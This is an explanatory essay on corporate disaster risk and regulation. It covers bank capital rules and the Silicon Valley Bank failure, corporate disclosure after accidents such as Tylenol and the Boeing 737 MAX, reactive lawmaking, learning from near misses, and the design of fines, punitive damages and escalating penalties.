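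- Capital requirements make a bank fund more of its assets with shareholders' money. Shareholders then bear more of any loss, and the bank can survive a worse one. Among the banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied, those with more capital in 2006 fared better in the crisis. The minimum was far too low, though, since every bank for which they report the main capital ratio was comfortably above it. Banks object that holding more capital makes lending more expensive.
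- Stress tests estimate what a bank would lose in a severe crisis and check whether it would have enough capital or cash left. They are a direct answer to disaster myopia, because a bank has to plan for the crisis however unlikely its managers think it is. They protect only against the kinds of crisis that someone thought to include.
- Resolution plans, also called living wills, set out how to close a bank without wider panic. If a government can let a bank fail safely, lenders have less reason to expect a rescue and more reason to watch the bank.
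- Deferred pay and clawback hold back part of a bonus for some years or let the company recover it later, so that a manager can't keep a reward for profits that turn into losses. Bhagat and Bolton recommend paying bonuses only in shares and options that executives can't cash in until two to four years after they leave.

Clawback works poorly against very rare events. At the example plant, a manager who had to return the extra $400,000 if an accident happened within ten years would still have about a 90% chance of keeping it. It would be more effective to take the money back for neglecting the precautions, even without an accident, but someone would have to notice the neglect.

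### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mainly technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their money. The bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in a review that also criticised its own staff.

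SVB had a clear warning about interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, it had been breaching its own long-term risk limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their money in the bank. Around the same time, it removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose, and removing them helped short-term profits. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns and included no measure of risk.

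SVB's disclosures to shareholders listed risk management and strong capital among the factors that affected bonuses, according to Bank Director's *How Boards Can Address Compensation Risk* (2023). The bank paid executives millions of dollars in bonuses for 2022 on the day it failed, according to Bank Director's *What Silicon Valley Bank's Failure Means for Incentive Compensation* (2023).

The other tools worked little better. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it had enough cash for a crisis. It slowly began arranging more funding, but it also switched to easier test assumptions. The Federal Reserve's stress test wouldn't have included SVB until 2024, and recent versions had assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis. SVB had the highest available rating for capital. The rules let it ignore losses on bonds it hadn't sold, and by the end of 2022 its losses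 on the bonds it planned to keep were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. SVB filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022.

Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors kept rating its management satisfactory until August 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that they did so because SVB was making good profits and its weak risk management hadn't yet led to losses. That reasoning is very close to disaster myopia, which supervisors are supposed to guard against. Staff then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action meant to make SVB fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. In February 2023, less than a month before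 the failure, SVB was specifically mentioned at a meeting with the Federal Reserve's Board on rising interest rates, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from SVB on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. The government protected all of SVB's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, but not its shareholders. Large depositors had done little to restrain SVB while it was growing, and after this rescue they will have even less reason to monitor other banks.

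The Federal Reserve partly blames the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on a 2018 law and the looser rules and gentler supervision that followed. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disagrees and puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The Federal Reserve has an obvious interest in playing down the effect of those rises. But the rises hit every bank and most survived, so they don't explain why SVB removed its hedges or why supervisors were so slow. The Federal Reserve's independent Inspector General also found that supervisors should have looked harder at SVB's interest rate risk, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*.

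### The rules since then

In July 2023 US regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks. The proposal would also have made banks of SVB's size count their unrealised losses on bonds available for sale. Banks campaigned hard against it, and regulators never adopted that version. In November 2025 they instead relaxed a limit on borrowing by the largest banks, effective April 2026. They argued, reasonably, that the old limit discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds, and they expected the change to reduce the capital required of the parent companies by less than 2%. The Federal Reserve also proposed in October 2025 to publish the models behind its stress tests, which would let outsiders find mistakes in the models but also help banks arrange their business to pass.

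The rules on pay are weaker still. In 2010 Congress told regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage banks to take inappropriate risks. The regulators published proposals in 2011, 2016 and 2024, but had no final rule at the start of 2026. Since 2023 companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to recover some executive bonuses if they correct their accounts, but this doesn't apply when a bank fails without having misstated its profits. Britain adopted much stricter rules after 2008, but in October 2025 its regulators decided to cut the time senior bankers must wait for their full bonuses from eight years to four.

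## How do firms and lawmakers respond after a disaster?

After an accident, the firm responsible often knows more about the cause than anyone else and has to decide how much to tell people. Warning the public, recalling a product or shutting a plant costs money immediately and may give victims evidence for their lawsuits. Denying the problem protects the firm's revenue but leaves the danger in place and risks a second disaster.

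Suppose a company owns several plants like the one in the running example. One explodes, and engineers suspect a faulty valve that all the plants share. Closing the others to replace the valves would cost $300 million and, by admitting the fault, add $400 million to what the company pays the first victims. Keeping them open until new valves arrive carries a 5% chance of another $10 billion explosion, an expected loss of $500 million. Society would benefit from spending $300 million to avoid that loss. But closing the plants would cost the company $700 million in total, so it keeps them open, even if it would certainly have to pay for all the harm from a second explosion.

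The extra $400 million goes from the company to its victims, so it isn't a cost to society. But it gives the company a financial reason not to be honest. American federal courts reduce this problem by generally not allowing victims to use a later repair as proof that the firm had been negligent. Victims can still often obtain the firm's own studies of what went wrong, which discourages firms from doing such studies.

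### Tylenol

In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that somebody had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the drug, first recalled the affected batches. On 5 October, six days after the first deaths, it recalled Tylenol capsules nationwide. The recall covered about 31 million bottles and cost more than $100 million. Tylenol's share of the market for non-prescription painkillers fell from about 35% to under 8%. The company brought the capsules back in sealed packaging before the end of the year, and within about a year Tylenol's share recovered to around 30%.

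Johnson & Johnson had unusually little to gain from denial during the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, although business schools often teach its response as proof that openness pays. The poisoned bottles came from different factories and turned up only around Chicago, so the evidence soon pointed to tampering after they left the factory. The company could therefore recall the capsules without admitting to making a dangerous product. The deaths were already national news, and the people at risk were its own customers, who could switch to another painkiller the same day. Some victims' families sued, arguing that the bottles were too easy to tamper with, and the company settled in 1991.

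The same subsidiary was less open when the fault was its own. In 2009 it hired contractors to buy packets of the painkiller Motrin from shops, because the tablets might not dissolve properly. It told them to behave like ordinary customers, and the company didn't announce a recall until later. A weak painkiller is much less dangerous than cyanide, so the comparison is imperfect, but the company's openness in 1982 clearly depended partly on the circumstances.

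### Boeing between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. The pilots didn't know MCAS existed, according to Fortune (2024).

Boeing had known for years that pilots might struggle with MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff published in 2020, draws on the company's internal documents. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about the test.

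Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the software. It had sold the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX delivered if the airline's pilots couldn't switch freely between the old and new models. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so Boeing could have owed this one customer $150 million.

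Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing what a faulty sensor could do and telling pilots to follow an existing emergency procedure. The bulletin didn't mention MCAS. Boeing began work on a software fix, but in January 2019 it proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it, the lowest level of training available.

The regulator, the FAA, also let the plane keep flying. In December 2018 it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Two months later, its head of aviation safety described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and blamed the pilots' performance, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

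On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. These pilots had heard of MCAS but still couldn't control the plane. Other countries grounded the MAX within days, and the United States followed on 13 March and kept it grounded for 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. That month it also reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

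A voluntary grounding after the first crash would also have been expensive. If a five-month grounding had cost a quarter as much as the 20-month one did, Boeing would have lost about $4.5 billion. On those figures, grounding the MAX would have saved Boeing money only if the chance of a second crash was above one in four. Lawsuits and lost sales would lower that threshold, but with fewer than 400 MAXs flying and a software fix expected within months, executives probably thought the chance was far smaller.

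Boeing was also under less pressure from customers than Johnson & Johnson had been. Its customers were airlines, which had ordered thousands of MAXs and would have waited years for replacements from Airbus. The passengers who bore the risk had no contract with Boeing, and most did not know which model they would fly on.

### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS. They agreed not to pursue the charge if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance with fraud laws for three years. This deal and the two that prosecutors negotiated later had similar fines:

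| Deal | Criminal fine | Other main terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | $243.6 million | $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to victims' families | Prosecutors found in May 2024 that Boeing had breached it |
| Guilty plea, July 2024 | Another $243.6 million | At least $455 million on compliance and safety; independent monitor | Judge rejected it in December 2024 |
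| Non-prosecution, May 2025 | Another $243.6 million | $444.5 million to families; spending on compliance, safety and quality | Judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) shows that the fine made up less than a tenth of Boeing's 2021 settlement over the 737 Max. The fine was also less than nine days of Boeing's 2018 profit. In the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing agreed that it had gained $243.6 million from the offence, the same amount as the fine. The fine therefore only took back Boeing's gain, which is too little to deter a firm that thinks it might not be caught.

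In 2021, compensation for the families of Boeing crash victims came to about $1.4 million per victim. A jury later awarded $29 million to the family of a single passenger, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Boeing's criminal fine was small, but its total losses were large, and most of them came from the grounding of its planes.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. ASIS International's *Boeing Agrees to Plead Guilty to Criminal Fraud Charge* connects the blowout to the prosecutors' finding that Boeing had broken its promises, but the formal finding concerned only Boeing's programme for preventing fraud.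 The blowout is evidence of poor manufacturing, but it doesn't show that the company was still hiding design flaws.

Boeing's 2025 deal with prosecutors let the company choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. Judge Reed O'Connor said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to block it, according to Insurance Journal. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

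Other families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The families' lawyer objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. In April the families asked all the court's judges to review the decision. Boeing and the government opposed the request (Chiem, 2026, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*).

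### Three attempts at steamboat safety

Lawmakers often act only after a disaster, and their first attempt may not work. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes how Congress passed three steamboat laws in the 19th century.

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. In July Congress passed a law requiring inspections. But the law didn't define a safe boiler, and it left local judges to appoint the inspectors. Most people who understood steamboats had a financial interest in building them, so some inspectors were poorly qualified.

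In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later. It required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers, but local officials still enforced it. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded, killing over 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people on board. It had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying far more people than it was built to carry.

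The *Sultana*'s owners had broken existing rules, so the main problem by then was enforcement. In 1871, 33 years after the first law, Congress created a national inspection service with uniform standards and the power to limit passenger numbers. The US Coast Guard continues this work today.

### Thalidomide and the Exxon Valdez

American drug law also changed after a disaster. Under a 1906 law, regulators had to find dangerous medicines after they went on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

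Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of high prices, but his bill made little progress. Then in July 1962 Americans learned that their country had nearly approved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Congress passed a stricter law within three months.

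The 1962 law mainly required companies to prove that a new drug worked. That requirement wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, and the existing safety rule had already let Kelsey keep it off the market. The scandal gave Kefauver the votes for a bill he had designed largely for other reasons.

Congress had spent more than a decade debating who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The law raised tanker owners' liability, required plans for responding to spills, and phased in double hulls, which put a second wall between the oil and the sea. *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) estimates that this design reduces the size of the average spill in a tanker accident by 62%.

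The Oil Pollution Act did much less about offshore drilling. Its $75 million cap on an operator's damages was still in force 20 years later, when BP's well blew out. The double hulls were a sensible response to Exxon Valdez, but they couldn't help with an accident at a well.

### Why rules come late and then weaken

Before a disaster, a few companies know what a new rule would cost them and have good reason to lobby against it. The people it would protect are scattered and mostly don't know they are in danger. Officials may also lack evidence, especially if a company holds it, as DuPont did with PFOA. A disaster produces evidence and public anger, so a bill that has been stalled for years can pass in weeks.

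New rules tend to address the last accident because investigators can establish how it happened, which they can't do for an accident that hasn't happened yet. Politicians also find it easier to explain a rule that would have saved people named in the newspapers.

The memory of a disaster then fades. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared flood insurance purchases in American communities before and after large floods. Purchases jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to their earlier level. They rose a third as much in communities that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Gallagher studied households, but voters and officials probably forget in the same way.

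Lawmakers and regulators have weakened some safety rules fairly quickly after disasters. In 2020, after the MAX crashes, Congress gave aircraft makers two years to meet a stricter standard for cockpit warnings. In December 2022 it exempted two new versions of the MAX but required Boeing to add other safety features. After BP's blowout, regulators issued stricter rules for offshore wells in 2016 and relaxed some of them in 2019. Congress loosened its post-crisis banking rules in 2018, five years before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Such changes may happen because people forget the disaster, or because experience shows that a rule costs more than it is worth.

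### Can a crisis produce rules that are too strict?

People who write rules in a hurry may pay too much attention to the latest victims and too little to the cost. A standard example is the British law of 1865 that required someone with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle and limited speeds to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* calls it a "spectacular regulatory miscalculation" because Parliament wrote it for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, and it later applied to much lighter cars.

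However, the red flag law isn't a good test of the argument about crises. There had been fatal accidents, but railway companies and horse-carriage operators had also lobbied for limits on their new competitors. The law did the most harm decades later, when vehicles had improved but the rules hadn't been adequately updated.

The 1962 drug law is a better test because economists have measured its effects. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used data from before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law. He concluded that the law left consumers as much worse off overall as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases would have.

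That estimate probably overstates the law's effect, because the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The larger American decline suggests that regulation had a substantial effect, although the two industries differed in other ways.

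The law also had large benefits that are not captured in a count of new drugs. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it found that about a third lacked good evidence that they worked. Patients had been paying for these drugs and sometimes taking them instead of something better.

The evidence suggests that the 1962 law delayed some useful drugs, but it doesn't show that the country would have been better off without it. Part of the delay was avoidable. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster even though companies still had to prove that their drugs worked.

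### Learning from near misses

Firms and regulators could learn from near misses instead of waiting for a disaster. The Lion Air plane that crashed in 2018 had nearly crashed the day before, when the same faulty sensor triggered MCAS. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew regain control, and they landed safely. The plane flew again the next morning with the sensor still in place.

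A warning light should have told the crew that the plane's two sensors disagreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had known since August 2017 that this light didn't work on more than 80% of MAXs, but had planned to wait until 2020 to fix it and hadn't told the FAA or the airlines. A working light might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor before the plane took off again, though Boeing and the FAA didn't consider the light critical to safety.

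People can also notice a near miss and draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge a manager who had made questionable decisions on a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed. In a separate exercise, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that earlier drives had ended safely took the risk more often, although everyone had the same information about the chance of damage.

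This is a mistake because a short run of luck is weak evidence of safety. At Texas City, eight vapour releases did no harm before the explosion. Even if each had a one in ten chance of igniting, there was a 43% chance that all eight would do no harm. A manager should have taken those releases as evidence of danger, because a well-run refinery would have had far fewer.

NASA made the same mistake with the space shuttle. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which investigators had pictures. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

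Organisations sometimes learn from near misses, especially frightening ones. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compared each airline's accidents with its own earlier record, using US data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning of serious danger.

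Firms can therefore learn from one another's disasters. American nuclear operators set up a joint safety institute within a year of the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. The airline study's findings on near misses are also fairly encouraging, but airlines have unusually good systems for reporting them. A chemical company may record a small leak as routine maintenance, and then nobody outside the plant can learn from it.

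## How should penalties be designed?

A firm that will probably never pay for the harm it does can still have good reason to be careful, if it would pay enough on the occasions when it does pay. Suppose it has to pay with probability *q* and pays *P* each time. Its expected penalty is then *q* × *P*. For the firm to count all of the harm *h*, these have to be equal, so

*P* = *h* / *q*.

Economists call 1/*q* the multiplier. An accident at the example plant does $10 billion of harm, so an owner with only a one-in-four chance of having to pay should be charged $40 billion. The $40 million precautions would then save the owner $80 million a year on average, the same as they save society. If the owner also paid 20 years late, the payment would have to be about $155 billion at a discount rate of 7%.

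A payment of $20 billion would be enough to make these precautions worth buying, because the owner breaks even at an expected penalty of $5 billion. But the owner would still undervalue every other way of reducing the risk. Also, few firms could pay $20 billion, let alone $40 billion.

### The deterrence trap

*No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) uses the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the fine needed to deter a crime is more than the company can pay. In its example, a company with $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the company has an 8% chance of being caught, the fine needed to cancel the gain is $12.5 million, more than the company owns. Once the chance falls below 10%, no fine the company can pay will deter it.

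The trap also catches firms that could compensate all their victims. Suppose the plant belongs to a firm worth $12 billion, which would have to pay after one accident in four. The firm could cover the full $10 billion of harm, so it isn't judgment-proof. But even if the fine took everything it owns, its expected loss would be only $3 billion per accident, and the precautions would save it only $24 million a year. Since they cost $40 million a year, the firm would need $20 billion in assets before any fine could make them worth buying.

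Coffee thought that safety and environmental violations usually had low odds of detection. Economists had mostly studied price-fixing, which is harder to hide than a dangerous shortcut that stays within one company, because it involves many firms and any of them can report the others.

His calculation starts from the firm's gain, while the multiplier starts from the harm. Cancelling the gain makes sense for conduct that nobody wants, such as bribery. For a useful but dangerous activity, a penalty based on the harm lets the firm weigh the danger against the activity's value. The choice matters a great deal because the gain from skipping a precaution is usually far smaller than the harm from a catastrophe.

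Judges also hesitate to impose fines that a company could only just pay, because workers, creditors and customers would suffer too. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) gives the example of Standard Chartered, a bank that paid $674 million for hiding transactions with Iranian clients. By Coffee's account, the bank gained about $7 billion. If it had a 25% chance of being caught, the fine needed to cancel the gain was $28 billion, which would almost certainly have bankrupted it.

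### Why actual penalties are lower

Many fines are small because a legislature fixed the maximum decades ago. In 1970 Congress let OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, fine employers up to $1,000 for a serious violation, meaning one likely to cause death or serious injury. The limit later rose to $7,000, and by 2018 it was $12,934. Viscusi points out in *The Fatal Failure of the Regulatory State* that matching the value of $7,000 in 1970 would have required a limit of at least $42,000.

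When US regulators decide whether a new safety rule is worth its cost, they count each death it would prevent as a loss of roughly $9–10 million. This figure comes from how much money people accept in return for small risks. Yet in 2016 the median federal fine for violations connected with a worker's death was $6,500, and in states that run their own programmes it was $2,500. Viscusi found the same gap in other fields:

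| Case | Deaths | Fine or settlement with the regulator | Per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP, Texas City explosion, 2005 | 15 | $21.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Imperial Sugar, dust explosion, 2008 | 14 | $6 million | $429,000 |
| Sara Lee, contaminated meat, 2001 | 15 (estimate) | $4.4 million | $293,000 |
| General Motors, faulty ignition switches, 2014 | 124 | $35 million | $282,000 |

The $35 million that General Motors (GM) paid was the most the road safety regulator could impose. Congress later tripled the limit, but even the new maximum would have come to only $847,000 per death.

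These figures leave out companies' other costs. GM also paid $900 million to end a criminal case and about $595 million to victims and their families, for a total of around $12 million per death. BP lost more than $1.5 billion at Texas City. An employer whose workers die may also face higher insurance premiums and have to offer higher wages. A $6,500 fine is therefore not the full price of a worker's death. Viscusi's comparison is most worrying for small employers and for violations that haven't yet killed anyone, because there may be little to pay beyond the fine. GM's total also doesn't include any multiplier, even though its engineers had known about the switch for years and the company might have kept the secret for longer.

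American criminal law lets courts exceed fixed limits on fines by charging a company up to twice what it gained or what its victims lost. Prosecutors have to prove the amount to a jury, which is difficult. In the San Bruno pipeline case, they dropped their request for such a fine before the verdict, which is why PG&E paid only $3 million. Even a fine of twice the gain removes the profit, on average, only if the firm is caught at least half the time.

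Tax deductions reduce what a company pays, but they distort its decisions less than people often suppose. US law generally doesn't let a company deduct fines, but it can usually deduct compensation, clean-up costs and punitive damages paid to private plaintiffs. At a tax rate of 21%, a $10 billion compensation bill costs the plant's owner $7.9 billion. The $40 million precautions are also deductible, so they cost $31.6 million. They still save twice what they cost, so the owner makes the same choice. The deduction weakens deterrence when the firm must deduct the cost of safety equipment over many years but can deduct damages immediately, or when a judge sets punitive damages without accounting for the fact that taxpayers will cover about a fifth of them.

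### The limits on punitive damages

Courts could apply the multiplier through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. If compensation is *h* and the firm has a probability *q* of having to pay it, punitive damages should be *h* × (1 − *q*) / *q*. For a firm that pays one time in four, punitive damages should be three times the compensation.

*Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) made large punitive damages much harder to win in maritime cases. A jury had ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and an appeals court had cut this to $2.5 billion. The US Supreme Court reduced it to $507.5 million, the same as the compensation, and held that punitive damages in such cases could not exceed compensation. Its main concern was that punitive damages were unpredictable. It noted that juries typically awarded less in punitive damages than in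 compensation, and it didn't think Exxon had acted maliciously or for profit.

A one-to-one ratio is right for a firm that pays half the time. Exxon's chance of escaping liability was much lower, because a tanker spilling oil onto the Alaskan coast was certain to be noticed. Under the multiplier theory, Exxon therefore needed to pay little or nothing beyond compensation, as long as the compensation covered the full harm. The ratio would be far too low for a hidden leak like DuPont's. The Court partly recognised this when it said that larger awards may be justified when wrongdoing is hard to detect.

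Outside maritime law, the Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will rarely permit punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more. This leaves more room than the maritime limit, since a firm that pays one time in ten would need a ratio of nine to one. But the Court ruled in 2007 that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit. When *q* is low because most victims never sue, this ruling undermines the multiplier, since the extra payment is meant to make up for those victims. Many states also set their own lower caps.

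### Punishing the unsafe act before anyone is hurt

A regulator can avoid most of these difficulties by fining the plant's owner for operating without the precautions. The fine then only has to offset the $40 million a year that the owner saves. If an inspector has a 25% chance of noticing the violation in any year, a fine of $160 million is enough.

| Chance of having to pay | Payment after an accident for the owner to count all the harm | Payment after an accident for the precautions to break even | Fine for missing precautions that cancels a year's saving |
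|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $40 million |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $80 million |
| 25% | $40 billion | $20 billion | $160 million |
| 10% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $400 million |

Even the $2 billion firm that no penalty after an accident could deter would respond to a $160 million fine imposed before one. The fine would also come while the manager who saved the money is still at the company, and it would work even if nobody there believed an explosion was likely.

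This approach works only if someone outside the firm knows which precautions matter and can check them. Actual fines are also far below these sums. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025. Fines of that size would cancel a $40 million saving only if inspectors found about 2,400 violations each year.

Some laws set the maximum fine as a share of the company's revenue. The European Union allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue for breaches of its data protection law and up to 10% for breaches of competition law, and its AI law also uses percentages. This keeps the limit up to date and stops it from becoming trivial for a very large company. But revenue is a poor guide to the harm a violation could cause or how much the company gains from it. If the plant's owner had revenue of $3 billion, a 4% fine would be $120 million, and with a 25% chance of detection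 the owner would still save money on average by skipping the precautions. A 10% fine would be enough to deter this. A new company with almost no revenue could run a very dangerous operation and face only a tiny fine.

Suspending a firm's right to operate is often a far bigger threat than a fine. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing more than 70 times as much as its 2021 criminal fine. A suspension both punishes the firm and removes the danger, and it works even on a firm that can't pay a fine. Inspectors can already order miners out of a dangerous part of a mine. If regulators had placed Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in the "pattern of violations" category, each new serious violation would have triggered such an order.

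Regulators are reluctant to suspend firms because suspension hurts people who did nothing wrong. Nobody could have shut down PG&E's whole network, for example, because its customers depended on it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies after its criminal conviction in 2002, and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

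### Fines paid in shares

Coffee proposed avoiding the deterrence trap by having companies pay fines in new shares, issued to a fund for crime victims that would then sell them. If a court fined a $20 billion company $4 billion, the company would issue enough shares to give the fund a 20% stake. Existing shareholders would lose a fifth of their investment, but the company would have as much cash as before, so it wouldn't have to close plants or dismiss workers.

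Courts could impose larger fines if companies paid them in shares to a fund, because a company's shares are usually worth much more than the cash it could raise. Managers who own shares or options would also lose money, and they might worry that someone would buy the fund's stake and take over the company. Shareholders would have more reason to ask about legal risks.

An equity fine raises the maximum penalty, but only to the value of the whole company, so a $12 billion firm still can't pay $40 billion. The shares may also be worth very little after a catastrophe, a risk that PG&E's fire victims had to accept. Shareholders may not monitor the company closely either, because institutions hold more than 70% of the shares in large American companies and spread their investments so widely that a heavy fine on any one company barely affects them. Coffee reports that Scotland and Australia have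 studied equity fines, but he doesn't expect the United States to adopt them.

### More inspections or bigger fines?

For a firm that cares only about its average losses, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the fine, until the fine exceeds what the firm can pay. A manager who thinks a disaster is almost impossible, or expects to leave before one happens, may also respond more to monthly inspections than to the threat of a large fine after a disaster.

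Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied how pollution at 508 large American chemical plants varied with the likelihood and size of federal penalties between 1995 and 2001. They measured pollution as the solid waste each plant discharged into water as a share of what its permit allowed. Where enforcement was strong, both a higher chance of punishment and larger penalties reduced pollution, and the chance of punishment mattered more. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either one was associated with more pollution.

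Earnhart and Friesen explain the second result by proposing that some managers obey the law because they think they should, and that a small fine leads them to see a violation as something they can pay for. They didn't observe the managers' motives, so other explanations are possible. The plants were also discharging less than a third of their permitted amount on average, so the study mostly measures how far plants stay below a limit and is weaker evidence about deliberate lawbreaking. Evidence from ordinary crime also suggests that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, but some laboratory experiments have found the opposite.

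### Penalties that rise for repeat violators

A regulator with few inspectors can concentrate on firms that have already broken the rules. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators". These plants face more inspections and larger fines until they have fixed every outstanding problem. A Texas refinery received this label in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. When it had another minor release the next year, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and lost the label in 2013.

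Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this system achieves, using more than 2.3 million quarterly records of plants in polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. They inferred from the plants' behaviour how burdensome investment, fines and the high-priority label were to different plants, then simulated how the plants would behave under other rules. If the EPA stopped treating repeat violators more harshly but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its existing level without escalation, the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines.

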